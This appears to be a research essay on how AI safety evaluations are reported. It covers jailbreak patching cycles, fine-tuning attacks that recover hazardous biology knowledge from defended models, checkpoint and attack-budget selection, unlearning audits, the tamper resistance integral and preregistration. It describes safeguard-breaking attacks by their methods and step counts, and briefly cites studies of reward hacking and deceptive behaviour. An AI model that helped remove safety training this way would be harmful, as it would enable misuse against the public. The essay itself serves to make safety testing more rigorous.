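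The ranking of two models can reverse during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often over 20 turns in the chat interface. ChatGPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. A four-turn test would therefore favour ChatGPT-4o, the older model. ChatGPT-5's pattern is probably better for a user whose condition is worsening. Each curve is based on only 14 conversations.

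OpenAI has since reported that, in tests of summaries that give GPT-5.5 Instant safety-relevant context, the model's safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. If these are relative gains, their importance depends on the starting rate, since a 52% improvement would raise a 20% rate to about 30% and a 60% rate to about 91%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 over both short and longer sequences. A plot of the safe response rate at each turn would let others check where the improvement begins and ends.

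### When a fast patch is worth having

Developers can reasonably count a patch that fails in three months as a success if it blocks real misuse until then and another patch follows. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make jailbreaks harder to develop, find the serious ones before criminals do, and keep updating its classifiers. OpenAI also runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme. UK AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can give society time to prepare.

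Whether this works depends on the time f that attackers need to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the time r that the developer needs to notice it and ship the next fix. If attackers always start searching again immediately, the system is vulnerable for a fraction r/(f + r) of the time. If r is three days and f is 30 days, that fraction is 9%. If f is instead six hours, as it was for UK AISI's experts with GPT-5.5, it is 92%. Cutting r to one hour would then reduce it to 14%.

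The same patching speed can therefore be very good or nearly useless, depending on how quickly the next jailbreak arrives. Most attackers are less skilled than UK AISI's experts, which helps the developer. But r includes the time before anyone notices the jailbreak, which can be very long if the attacker keeps it secret.

The harm done before a fix matters as much as the share of time the system is vulnerable. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the weakness gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and fixing it added little security. Anthropic also says the patch's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

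Developers could support the case for rapid patching by publishing when each serious jailbreak was first used, noticed and fixed, and what people obtained through it. Figures from real use are especially valuable because they come closer to the outcome people care about than reruns of old prompts do. For instance, OpenAI has estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. However, outsiders can't repeat that measurement without access to the data.

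The best evidence would come from an outside team that returned on dates set in advance, had the same number of expert hours available each time, and tried to break the system in new ways. If patching works, the hours needed to find a jailbreak should rise from one visit to the next without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests. If each new jailbreak takes about as long as the last, the patches are only removing known attacks. UK AISI's repeated rounds with GPT-5.6 were close to this design, and publishing the hours for each round would show which was happening.

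## Surveys and audits of what papers disclose

Repeating a test can show that one published result depended on when the researchers measured it, but finding out how common this is takes a survey of many papers. Existing surveys mostly record what authors disclose, because checking whether a paper states a step count is easier than finding out why the authors chose it.

### The attack budgets that papers have tested

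In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues list the fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier papers, all of which tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from language models with at least a billion parameters. The teams led by Hu, Fan, Che and Sheshadri used at most 20 steps. Those led by Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi used more, with maximums ranging from 398 to 1,000 steps, and Qian's team, Deeb and Roger, and Łucki's team ran even longer attacks.

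The last column below is an addition to the original table. It is the largest batch size times the largest step count, which is an upper limit on the number of examples a model processed in one run, counting repeats.

| Paper | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
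| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
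| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attacks in the earlier papers range from 8 to 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step attack used one example at a time, so it processed at most 3,000 examples, while 398 steps with larger batches could cover more than 12,000. Ranking the attacks by steps can therefore give a different order than ranking them by examples.

O'Brien and colleagues call the comparison rough because the papers also differ in their models, fine-tuning data, text lengths and training settings. Each column gives the maximum from any experiment in a paper, so a row may combine figures from different runs. The step counts are how long the attacks ran, which can be much longer than they needed to succeed, as in some of Qi and colleagues' tests. The 500 steps listed for TAR may come from the revised paper, as the first version has 5,000.

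The list also mixes papers about attacks with papers about defences. Breaking a model in only 8 steps makes an attack more impressive, but surviving 8 steps would be very weak evidence that a safeguard is durable.

The table doesn't show why researchers stopped where they did, but some papers explain their choices. Ataee and Triantafillou justify the step size in their small relearning attack as the cautious end of the range that earlier studies had used to recover knowledge. Singh and colleagues searched over step counts and settled on 600 because they wanted the strongest relearning test of the methods they compared, including their own. They chose that number after seeing results, but this made their own method look worse, so late selection isn't always self-serving.

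Authors can also disclose a choice that introduces bias. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of unlearning, reports selecting the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. If the reported accuracy comes from the same test set, the disclosure at least lets readers allow for selection bias.

### Authors' claims and other teams' tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), gives developers' claims in fine-tuning examples (thousands or tens of thousands) and the result of outside tests in steps (several hundred). The TamperBench paper by Hossain and colleagues cites this review but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap between them look like a factor of ten or a hundred.

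A developer's claim of 10,000 examples and an outside team's finding of 300 steps could be consistent, because the units differ. With a batch size of 64, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples once takes only about 156 steps, and 300 steps cover 19,200 examples. The units don't explain every case, though, since the original claim for TAR was already in steps.

Casper and colleagues offer the comparison to the best of their knowledge of the literature. They cite many papers but don't match each claim to a repeat test of the same defence, so the review gives no average gap or failure rate. Casper also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the TamperBench paper, so the three sources are not independent.

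Even if the gap is real, it may exist because developers used weaker attacks, rather than because they chose a flattering moment to report. The review notes that several defences train against only a narrow class of tampering, and that testing every combination of step size, training method and data is impractical. A developer who tries a few combinations and finds that none breaks the defence can honestly report a success. An outside team can then concentrate on the finished defence's weak points. The repeat tests of TAR fit this explanation, since they exposed unstable attacks and too few runs but no sign of misreporting.

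The outside figure could be biased too. A team that fails to break a defence has a less exciting paper to publish, so published tests may make defences look weaker than they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that developers' reports can have the opposite bias, emphasising the defences they evaluated and omitting attacks they never ran. It concludes that neither kind of publication is an unbiased census.

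Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release, so most such models have no developer's claim to compare. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the gpt-oss report described extensive attacks but did not give the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

### An audit of released checkpoints

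A different kind of audit tests released models. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, tested released image classifiers and found that a setting nobody had recorded could change the published results.

The setting concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using a stored mean and variance. The network collects these statistics from the images it processes, separately from the training steps that adjust its weights. A reference model retrained without the forget set gets its statistics only from retained images. An unlearned model has the statistics its unlearning procedure left, and none of the releases Shen and Li examined records how those statistics were computed.

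They first confirmed that 263 released checkpoints reproduced their published scores. For 221 of these, they recalculated the statistics ten times, each time from a different sample of retained images, without changing any weights. They counted a checkpoint as moved only if its accuracy on the forget set rose by more than 1.2 percentage points all ten times. A checkpoint whose typical shift was exactly 1.2 points would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing this test.

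By this rule, 47 of the 221 checkpoints moved. Shen and Li had set the margin beforehand, based on the typical spread between random seeds in the main release. With a margin of 1.0 points, 56 checkpoints would have counted as moved, and with 1.5 points, 31 would have.

Few of these shifts affected whether a checkpoint passed. The main release accepts an unlearned model if its accuracy on removed images is within 5 percentage points of its accuracy on test images. For one checkpoint, recalculating the statistics widened this difference from 4.1 to 5.7 points, turning a pass into a fail. Across the releases, 14 verdicts initially changed, some in each direction. Shen and Li then applied two checks:

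- Twelve of the 14 still changed when they started from the published accuracy instead of their own measurement of it.
- Four of the 14 changed by more than recalculation alone shifts models that have had nothing removed.

Only two verdicts passed both checks, and those two also held in all ten recalculations. Shen and Li treat these two as proof that such reversals exist but do not estimate how common they are. They also trained 45 new checkpoints close to the 5-point limit. Twenty moved beyond a margin set for that group, but no verdict changed.

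Both ways of obtaining the statistics are defensible, so the recalculated score isn't the "correct" one. The size of the shift also depends on how the recalculation is done. Shen and Li report correcting an error in their first version that had roughly doubled the largest average shift for any method, from 2.47 to 5.02 points.

#### Why a method's average does not describe one checkpoint

In Shen and Li's test, one unlearning method's average shift of 0.83 points was equivalent to no change at the 1.2-point margin. Yet 8 of its 45 checkpoints shifted by more than that margin, and the average combines them with many that hardly moved. The average helps predict how the method will perform over many runs, but a company that plans to release one checkpoint needs the result for that checkpoint.

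A method's average can also be harder to measure than the result for a single checkpoint. A checkpoint from another method moved by 3.8 points, and repeating the recalculation changed that figure by only about 0.06 points. But the method's average was too uncertain to classify, because the release contained only three variants of the method. Shen and Li also tested three quick measures for predicting which checkpoints would move, but none worked across methods.

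#### What the papers documented

Shen and Li then searched the unlearning literature for mentions of these statistics. Of the 42 papers that met their inclusion rule, 19 compared networks that use batch normalisation with a retrained reference. Four of those 19 mentioned the statistics, including one that is about recalculating them. An earlier search of 14 papers had found no mentions, but after finding these four, Shen and Li withdrew the stronger claim that papers never name the setting.

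Researchers may have handled the statistics consistently without reporting it, so the count of four in 19 measures documentation, as Shen and Li explicitly state. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the statistics to improve a score. The shifts occurred because the statistics had gone out of date as the weights changed. They do not show that removed data survived in the statistics, since replacing some of the retained images with removed ones in the recalculation changed accuracy on the forget set by only 0.015 points on average.

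This mechanism doesn't apply to language models, which generally use layer normalisation or a variant called RMSNorm. Both calculate their statistics from each input, so there are no stored averages to go out of date. Shen and Li also checked the scaling factors that developers fit when they compress a model, which any architecture can have. Scores didn't change for any of the 118 checkpoints. These included 47 transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but all 47 were image models, so the result doesn't measure how much a language model's score would change.

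### Is late selection common?

No study appears to have directly counted how often safety researchers choose a checkpoint, attack budget or evaluation delay after seeing the results. There is much better evidence about how such selection can affect a score than about how often it happens.

Papers rarely reveal how the checkpoint, step count or evaluation delay was chosen. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten surveyed ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020. None reported uncertainty or tested whether its improvement was statistically significant. Trosten also lists cherry-picking training runs as a questionable practice, but left it out of the survey because it is hard to detect from publications alone.

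Missing information is easier to count. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 AI evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. This standard is demanding, because a combination that lacks one setting counts the same as one that lacks them all. The data also covers AI evaluation in general, not just safety interventions. Even a complete record might not reveal choices made after seeing the results, because *Evaluation Cards* leaves the recording of commitments made before a test to separate systems such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance.

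In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of how testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or specified concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a developer would have accepted an unfavourable result or explained it away.

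One example from these reports shows why an unusual choice doesn't prove selective reporting. On a multiple-choice virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. In a harder format that required selecting every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had used the easier format, which hid the difference, but the test's creators published their recommendation of the harder one only after the o3 report came out.

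In jailbreak research, *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that changing the evaluation threshold alone can move an attack success rate by up to 54 percentage points. It also states that most published results fix none of the settings it studied, but gives no count. In a neighbouring field, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that for 67% of 24 AI systems built to do research, the developers stated how many attempts they had made and how they had selected the result. The lack of a statement for the other third doesn't show that those developers picked their best attempt.

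The most direct evidence of selection comes from program code. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined intrusion-detection software and found four systems whose code chose a checkpoint using the test answers. It then chose a checkpoint for each of 40 trained models in two ways, first using the model's own test answers and then using only the scores of the other 39 models. The first method raised the average detection score by between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the configuration. The second changed the score by at most 0.04 compared with keeping the last checkpoint, so the gain did not come from some earlier checkpoint being better for all the models.

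The researchers say their findings apply to the code they inspected and don't show how common the problem is in their field. A similar audit of safety papers could find selection rules written into the code, but it would miss cases where a researcher looked at a plot of the results and picked a checkpoint by hand.

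## Reporting rules that would prevent selection after the fact

Selection after the fact is easier to prevent than to detect, but preventing it takes several rules because each rule removes only one bias.

### Rules for the checkpoint

A team can write down how it will choose a checkpoint before it tests any of them. The rule can be as simple as "keep the last one" or as detailed as "of the checkpoints that keep 95% of the original model's general ability, keep the one with the lowest attack success rate on these 200 requests". Either rule stops the team from switching to another step once it sees the final scores. The rule also has to say in numbers what counts as a broken model. Maharjan and Liu decided this partly by judgement, and their conclusion about one unlearning method depended on that decision.

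A rule fixed in advance can still favour the team's own method, as Yao's may have done. A rule that keeps the lowest score also tends to keep one that is low partly by luck. Choosing on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this selection bias, provided the team looks at the second set only once, but it can't correct for a lucky training run.

Chang and colleagues recommend separately reporting the selected checkpoint's gain over the final one. This takes one extra evaluation and shows how much the result depends on selection. If the selected checkpoint has an attack success rate of 12% and the final one has 14%, the choice hardly matters, but if the final one has 45%, anyone who wants to use the method also needs the selection rule. Even with this gain reported, readers can't tell whether the researchers set the length of the run after seeing where the curve looked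 good.

Comparisons between unlearning methods should also match them on how much they removed, because a method that removed little leaves little to recover, which can make weak forgetting look durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint after every epoch, running the relearning attack on all of them, and comparing two methods where their accuracy on the forget set was almost the same. The proposed addition still reduced recovery. Authors can still pick the most flattering matched pair, so they should fix the level of forgetting beforehand or show every pair.

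### Rules for the attack

A relearning result at one step count can be badly misleading. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a model that showed the unwanted behaviour in 2% to 3% of tests after fine-tuning on ten examples, and in 88% after twenty-five. Plotting the whole curve would prevent anyone from presenting the first result alone.

Reporting a curve requires extra evaluations but no extra training runs, which weakens the usual objection about cost. However, a curve still has to end at some point, and it describes only one attack with one group of settings.

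Giving every method the same budget and reporting peak recovery stops authors from attacking a rival's method for longer than their own, or from ending their own test when recovery dips. Yoon and colleagues used this rule to re-examine the BLUR results. Noise pushes the peak upwards, so the evaluator should also retest the peak step on fresh questions. Equal step counts don't guarantee equally strong attacks, since a step size that works against one defence may be far too small for another. A fairer budget allows the same number of attempts to find damaging settings against each method.

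*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of step size by attacking a series of published defences at five step sizes. The TAR model scored only 31% on hazardous biology questions after 510 steps at the smallest step size, but reached 64% after about 66 steps at a larger one. Most of the other defences also lasted for hundreds of steps at the smallest step size and for tens at the larger ones.

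Papers should therefore state the number of steps, the step size, the optimiser, the number of tokens processed and the compute used. Token counts let readers compare attacks with different batch sizes, and compute figures let them estimate what an attack would cost. Together, these details help readers recognise an attack that ran for many steps but made only small updates to the model.

Reporting rules don't show that the attack was capable of succeeding. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports relearning results for several optimisers, step sizes and training lengths. No model recovered anything with one optimiser, and every model lost its general ability with another. The paper concludes that results from settings like these provide no evidence about robustness. Evaluators can check for this problem by running the same attack on a model known to be fragile. If the attack fails there too,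 it was too weak to test the new defence.

Repeating the attack with several seeds shows how much the result depends on luck, which is how Qi and colleagues exposed the weakness of TAR. Five runs are enough to reveal attacks that often succeed, but can miss those that rarely do. An attack that succeeds in one run out of ten would fail in all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require 29 runs. The report should give the worst run for the defense and the full range, because an average can hide a successful attack.

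Adding seeds takes more compute than adding points to a curve, since each seed needs its own training run. But most of the extra compute is needed for claims of durability. An evaluator can show that a safeguard can fail with a single run that breaks it. Someone who claims it holds has to show that it held repeatedly, which seems reasonable for the stronger claim.

If no run breaks the safeguard, the correct wording is "not broken by step 500 in these attacks", because the result is only a lower bound on the hitting time of those attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) concludes that its method "effectively prevents" the recovery of knowledge, which is more than its tests of up to three epochs and up to 60 examples can show. In the test of up to three epochs, accuracy on hazardous biology questions stayed at about 26%, close to its starting level. With 60 examples, the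 most tested, it rose by about ten points to 36%, compared with 63% for ordinary NPO. The method clearly slowed recovery, but given that rise, "slows" would have been a better word than "prevents".

### The tamper resistance integral

A curve is hard to rank, so some researchers want a single number that summarises it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose the tamper resistance integral:

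TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

Here t is the number of attack steps so far, and T is the total. S, for safety, is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. C, for capability, is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. A model that gets 30% of the hazardous questions and 60% of the general ones right scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 at that step, and the integral is the area under the curve of these scores. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so the researchers must have divided the area by T. Without that division, a constant score of 0.42 over 500 steps would give 210.

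The study tested 11 models, including three with published defences. It ran four kinds of 500-step fine-tuning attack on each model, with tests at the start and after every 100 steps.

The integral is more informative than a test before and after the attack. A safeguard that fails at step 50 and one that fails at step 400 can look identical at step 500, but their integrals differ. Multiplying safety by capability at each step also means that a model gets little credit for being safe only when it is broken. Multiplying two separate averages would not ensure this, because the model could be safe early on and capable later.

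But T is also a reporting window. Suppose the score is 0.45 until a safeguard fails and 0.20 afterwards. Over 500 steps, a safeguard that fails at step 400 has an integral of 0.40, and one that fails at step 50 has an integral of 0.23. Over 5,000 steps, the same two safeguards have integrals of 0.22 and 0.20. If the curves cross, changing T can also reverse the ranking.

One area can hide an early failure as well. In this invented example, both models keep 60% accuracy on general questions throughout.

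| Attack step | Model A, hazardous questions right | Model B, hazardous questions right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% |
| 100 | 60% | 35% |
| 200 to 500 | 25% | 35% |
| Tamper resistance integral | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Model A wins, although an attacker could keep the copy from step 100. Such a curve is plausible, because Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models often got worse and then temporarily recovered during an attack.

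The noise is also large compared with many of the differences. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With capability at 0.5, an error of that size moves the score by about 0.023. Testing at six points barely reduces this error, because every test uses the same 100 questions. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since all the models answer the same questions.

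The evidence for the best-scoring defence is weak. A version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321. The undefended model used for comparison was a different release, Llama 3.1, and scored 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models.

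The TAR model ranked last, but its score is 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety figure of 0.917 means that it answered only about 8% of four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. The integral correctly gave it a low score, because its low capability reduced the total.

Phi-3-Mini scored highest, although it has no special defence against tampering. The integral doesn't subtract the starting score, so it combines resistance to tampering with the model's initial capability and initial lack of hazardous biology knowledge. The integral is a useful summary alongside the curve, the worst point and the hitting time, but it can't replace them.

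Fixing the limit T before the test prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result, even if the value is somewhat arbitrary. A developer can often base T on how people will use the model, for example by setting it to the length of the longest fine-tuning job that a company allows. Otherwise, reporting the integral at 100, 500 and 5,000 steps shows whether the ranking depends on T.

### How medical registries exposed changed outcomes

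All these rules work better if outsiders can check that a team set them before seeing its results. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that, from 2005, they would consider only clinical trials registered in advance in a public database. Each entry states the primary outcome (the main result researchers will use to judge the treatment) and when they will measure it, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper.

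Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, compared the registered and reported primary outcomes of 285 trials in 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases. In 76 trials, the two differed. The most common discrepancy, found in 32 of the 76, was in when researchers assessed the outcome. The equivalent in AI safety research is reporting results from a different fine-tuning step than the one planned.

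Such changes are common elsewhere too. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found changed primary outcomes in 104 of 212 trials. In 21 of them, the researchers kept the outcome but changed the time frame or how they measured it. Only 16 of the 104 explained the change. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a study of 389 trials in which a third had changed a registered primary outcome. The trials with changed outcomes reported larger effects than the others.

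A changed outcome doesn't prove that anyone picked the better result. Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers can have good scientific reasons for a change, and that what matters is when they made it and whether they disclosed it. In the study by Shang and colleagues, the change favoured a statistically significant result in 32 of the 56 changed trials that had registered in advance, only slightly more than half.

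Registration also depends on enforcement. Shang and colleagues found that 41 of 282 trials in journals that required registration were unregistered, and about a fifth of all registered trials were registered late. Registration hasn't stopped researchers from changing outcomes, but it lets others count the changes. AI safety has no such count because there are so few public plans to compare with the papers. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration.

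### Preregistration in AI research

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that use AI agents much as psychologists use human participants. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding answers. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested language models in 2,430 ways for anchoring, a human bias in which an irrelevant number sways a person's answer. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the setup. A plan for testing a safety intervention would need the same fields, plus the checkpoint rule, the attack budget and the dates of any later tests.

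Some AI safety researchers have begun to preregister their studies, with varying degrees of outside control. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis code before each experiment and dated any later amendments. But the plans are in the project's own repository and will become public only when the article is published. Shen and Li fixed the thresholds for their unlearning audit on 29 August 2026 and began collecting its main data the next day.

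A private plan is better than none because it disciplines the team that wrote it, but it gives outsiders much less assurance than a publicly registered one. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), on a language model specialised in longevity research, states that only a private repository records when the researchers froze their plan. The paper prints the plan's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use it to check that a copy released later is the same file, but a hash first printed in a finished paper can't prove that the plan came before the results. A public registry can prove this because someone outside the team records the date.

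*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, registered its hypotheses on the Open Science Framework. It acknowledges that exploratory tests had informed those hypotheses, which makes them weaker as predictions.

An independently dated plan doesn't prove that a team followed it. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI systems generalise, had a protocol deposited with a third party. The protocol required all 60 training runs to finish before any of them was evaluated. The team's software instead tested each final checkpoint as soon as it was ready, so the team saw results before correcting an error and reaching its verdict. The team reports that it didn't change the protocol based on those results. Without the deposited protocol, nobody outside the team would have known that evaluation was meant to wait.

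AI experiments are also so cheap that a team can try many versions first and register whatever worked. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This makes dishonesty riskier but still relies on researchers telling the truth. Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. That reply is convincing for prompts and only slightly less so for fine-tuning small models.

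*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger solution, committing to test models that do not exist yet. The researchers first ran their experiment on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the final protocol and the rules for which future models would qualify. They later applied the protocol to six models released after that date, which nobody could have secretly tested beforehand. Safety researchers could do the same by registering an attack and a failure threshold, then applying them to the next open-weight models that qualify.

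Researchers can still explore under these rules. Many weaknesses in safeguards are found when somebody tries something unplanned, and a rule that discouraged this would make safety research worse. Vaccaro only asks authors to label such work as exploratory and to retest the interesting findings under a fixed plan. Chang and colleagues worked this way, reanalysing old training runs and then fixing a protocol for 12 new ones. A plan can also contain conditions, such as "if the safeguard fails before step 100, we will repeat the attack and test every ten steps".

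A major limit of preregistration is that a team can register a weak attack, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report that the intervention withstood it. The plan prevents the team from choosing the attack budget after seeing the results, but only outside testers who are free to choose their own attacks can show whether that budget was a serious test.

### What a safe rating gets right

Qi and colleagues recommend the TL-15 burglary rating for safes as a model. The rating covers only attackers with a specified level of skill, using specified tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover explosives or longer attacks. A similar claim for a language model might be "five experienced testers, using these four kinds of fine-tuning and up to 1,000 steps per run, did not raise accuracy above 40%". Another team can check that claim, and a developer can decide whether that level of resistance is enough.

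Qi and colleagues distinguish two purposes for such claims: preventing ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident, and stopping determined attackers. A limit of 1,000 steps may be plenty for the first purpose, but the comparison with safes is weaker for the second. Delaying a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so the step limit describes only how much fine-tuning an attack takes. The analogy works well when a company offers fine-tuning on its own servers, because the company can enforce a limit.

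Publishing the budget also lets developers tune their defences to it. A safeguard might hold for the 1,000 steps in the standard test and collapse soon after. Something similar happened when Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weakened attack. Testers can make such tuning harder by publishing the limits but keeping some attacks secret until the developer has submitted the final weights. They can also continue a few randomly chosen runs to ten times the official length, which would reveal a sudden failure just past the limit.

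Official guidance supports these ideas only in general terms. Qi and colleagues report that a 2024 document from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risks of open models. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards recommend that developers state which attackers a safeguard has to stop and plan further assessments after release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies with the most capable models to run reproducible evaluations that match what realistic attackers could do. Both the British and European documents are therefore relevant to the attack budget, and the British one is also relevant to the evaluation delay, but neither specifies how to choose a checkpoint or how many fine-tuning steps are enough.

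### One result reported in two ways

Suppose a model fulfils 48% of harmful requests, and a team trains it to refuse them, saving ten checkpoints during training. Both columns below describe this experiment, and every number in the first column is accurate.

| | Reported badly | Reported well |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | "Our method cuts the attack success rate to 6%." (Best of ten checkpoints, on the 100 requests used to choose it) | Step 400, chosen on 100 requests by a rule registered beforehand: 11% on 400 new requests. Final checkpoint, step 500: 15% |
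| General ability | Not mentioned | Refuses 5% of harmless requests, up from 3% |
| Attack | "The safeguard survives fine-tuning." (One run, 50 steps) | Five seeds, up to 1,000 steps and 2 million tokens each, at the most damaging of four step sizes. The same attack broke a known fragile model in every run |
| Recovery | "The rate stays at 7%." | Peak rate in each run: 44%, 58%, 63%, 66% and 71%. Full curves published |
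| Hitting time (rate of 50%) | Not mentioned | Between steps 240 and 700 in four runs; not broken by step 1,000 in the fifth |
| Evaluation delay | Not mentioned | Tested before release only; outside retest due in six months, with the testers' hours fixed now |
| Claim | "A robust defence against misuse" | "Reduces harmful answers in the released model. Slows this attack but does not reliably stop it within 1,000 steps" |
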